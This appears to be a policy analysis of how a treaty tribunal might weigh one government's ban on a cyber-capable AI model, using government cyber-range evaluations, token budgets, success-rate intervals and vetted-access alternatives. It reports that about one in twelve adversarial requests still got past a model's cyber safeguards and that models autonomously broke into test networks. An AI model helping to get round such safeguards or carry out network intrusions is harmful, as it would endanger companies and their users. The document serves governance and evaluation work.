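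*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on the harder network, using a median of 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 70 million tokens would have reduced that to six successes at most, unless the model had used fewer tokens.

If the treaty left the budget open, B could test Kestrel with 20 million tokens and A with 500 million, and both could report their results honestly. Fixing the budget at 100 million tokens solves that problem, but attackers won't observe the limit. At the price of those runs, 100 million tokens cost about $230, and a criminal gang could spend many times that. It would be better to set the budget as the amount of money a plausible attacker would spend, and let the expert committee convert it into tokens every few months.

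### Which government has to defend itself

The choice of trigger determines which government must defend its conduct. If any success counts, Kestrel has crossed the common minimum. The tribunal would then presume that A acted lawfully, provided A applies the same threshold to domestic models. B would have to justify letting the company sell Kestrel to the public without extra safeguards.

If the trigger is three successes in ten, Kestrel is below the minimum, so B has done nothing wrong and A has to justify going further than the treaty requires. One more successful run would reverse their positions. Reported results for GPT-5.5 already differ by one run, since the news report on the later Mythos test gives it three completions in ten instead of two.

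Suppose the treaty uses the rule of three in ten, so that A has to make its case.

**Is the risk ascertainable?** B argues that the test network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI made the same point about Mythos Preview, and could not say whether that model would succeed against well-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that GPT-5.5 also succeeded on a network without active defences.

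But AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gave it access. Kestrel finished the same course twice, and A has plenty of small companies without security staff. The tribunal should find the risk ascertainable for those companies. A has not shown a risk to banks or power stations, so it can't use them to justify the ban.

**Does the evidence reasonably support a restriction?** A relies on AISI's method and Anterola and colleagues' harm estimates. In their example of ransomware against large companies, Kestrel's interval would put the extra harm between about $0.5 billion and $11 billion a year, a range that includes A's limit. B correctly says that the low end is just as consistent with the data, but a government that goes beyond the minimum only has to show coherent reasoning from respectable evidence, so A should win this point.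 A's case would be weaker if it presented the simulation's success rate as the rate against real companies, because Anterola and colleagues warn that the test does not measure that.

B's best argument is that A has not treated like cases alike. The domestic model failed all ten attempts, but its true completion rate could be as high as 0.31, which is well inside Kestrel's interval. If the two models were equally capable and completed two of 20 attempts between them, both completions would be Kestrel's 24 percent of the time by chance. A banned Kestrel but did not retest the domestic model.

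The difference could be real, so the tribunal shouldn't call it protectionism on this evidence. It should have both models retested with 40 attempts each. The tests can run side by side, so they would fit within the 60 days allowed for a first ruling. If Kestrel completed eight attempts and the domestic model none, their intervals would be 0.09 to 0.36 and 0 to 0.09. These barely touch, so the suspicion of bias would mostly disappear.

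### Would vetted access do as well as a ban?

A's restriction now has good support, but a complete ban may go further than A's limit requires. B proposes that the company keep selling Kestrel to everyone and add stronger filters. OpenAI has published its own tests of this kind of safeguard, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so a user who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can block an account after the first few, but filters alone are unlikely to reduce exposure to the 1.5 percent that A's limit allows.

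B then proposes that the company sell Kestrel only to vetted customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI did something similar in August, when it offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests. On the central estimates, vetted access would bring the harm below A's limit. Those estimates rest on guesses about how well vetting works, so B has to supply evidence that the seller's identity checks, monitoring and protection of the model's weights are effective. The tribunal makes its own judgment about the alternative, so it should appoint auditors instead of choosing between the governments' estimates.

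A ban also protects A less than it appears to, because people elsewhere can still use Kestrel to attack A's companies. Suppose 5 percent of the people who would misuse Kestrel against those companies live in A. The ban would stop at most that 5 percent and would also deprive A's security teams of a useful tool. If B required vetting for all of Kestrel's customers worldwide, the vetting would cover the other 95 percent as well.

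So A has more to gain from a settlement than from winning. In a settlement, A would replace its ban with vetted access, and B would require vetting for customers everywhere. If B offered to require vetting only for customers in A, A would be right to complain that most of the danger would remain, because it comes from customers elsewhere. A would still have to lift its ban, because the ban doesn't address that danger either.

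### Is it provisional, and when does it end?

In June, A could have declared the restriction provisional, because it had a test result specific to Kestrel but too few attempts for a proper assessment. The open question would have been whether Kestrel's completion rate exceeds 5 percent. A government can answer that within days by running 40 attempts, so it shouldn't get nine months. Once the eight completions are recorded, that part of the restriction needs an ordinary risk assessment.

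Nobody knows yet whether Kestrel could also beat a well-defended network. Testing this does justify a longer provisional period, because somebody has to build such a network first. AISI took five months to design, build and secure its next one.

The nine-month review would fall on 1 March 2027, and by then the market would have changed a good deal. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task models can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows almost fourfold in nine months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, so a review date based on either figure could easily be wrong.

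Other developers may also release models as capable as Kestrel. According to AISI, recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the jumps in capability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, anyone could download a Kestrel equivalent before March, and restricting Kestrel would mainly hurt its developer. The review should therefore happen after nine months or when an open-weight model completes the same test, whichever comes first.

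### The December result

If each stage had used all the time allowed, A's deadline for lifting the ban would have been 8 November. Two days later, AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on a new network, Zero Energy, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December:

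| Model | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Depends on the number of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 0.72 to 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 0.74 to 1 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. Either Astra model would set off any of the triggers above, so two governments could no longer argue about luck. They would argue about the conditions of the test. Suppose B's developer releases a successor to Kestrel with these results, and A restricts it:

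| Condition | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| AISI switched off the cyber safeguards | Somebody may get round them or steal the model | The public never gets the model in this form |
| No security team was watching | Many companies have none | A team might have stopped every run |
| A setup error gave extra access at the start | An attacker may already have a foothold | The models skipped part of the job of getting in |
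| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | The models had fewer possible ways in | The models had less to find their way through |

Testing without the safeguards is the right way to decide whether a model crosses a capability threshold, so B's objection fails on that question. But the safeguards do reduce the harm from a particular release, so B can use them to argue for lighter restrictions. OpenAI rates the model Critical and sells it with tighter safeguards, keeping the more permissive version for approved security users.

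B's objection to the setup error is stronger, because AISI did not intend the error. The models still had no login credentials, but they effectively started as if an attacker were already inside the network. AISI plans to run separate tests from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. A could restrict the model provisionally until it has those results, and would have to accept a lighter rule if the model failed from outside. The error casts less doubt on the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and failed every time.

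The test doesn't show what would happen against active defenders. Zorz adds that the range had automated protection but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an incident. B can't treat that gap as proof that defenders would win, since AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or human guidance could improve them. A can't treat the gap as proof of danger to defended companies either, so both governments have a reason to pay for a test with defenders.

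### How long a test stays useful

AISI expected Zero Energy to stay useful for much longer than it did. In April, AISI had warned that networks without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. Zero Energy was much better protected, but it failed to distinguish between the two Astra models on its first use. Both scored twelve out of twelve, which left no room for a stronger model to score higher. Their results differed only in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

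A graded set of tests lasts longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These tests still separate the models, and the Elite tier leaves room to measure better ones. The grades need work, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Before tying a legal duty to one grade in a treaty, governments would need to check that the grades rank challenges by difficulty.

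A test can remain useful as a trigger after it stops being useful for ranking models, because a model that completes the old network every time has still crossed the old threshold. The trigger becomes useless only when nearly every model on the market sets it off, including open-weight models that no government can recall. Models first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, the first of them would complete it between August and November, before the Kestrel restriction came up for review.
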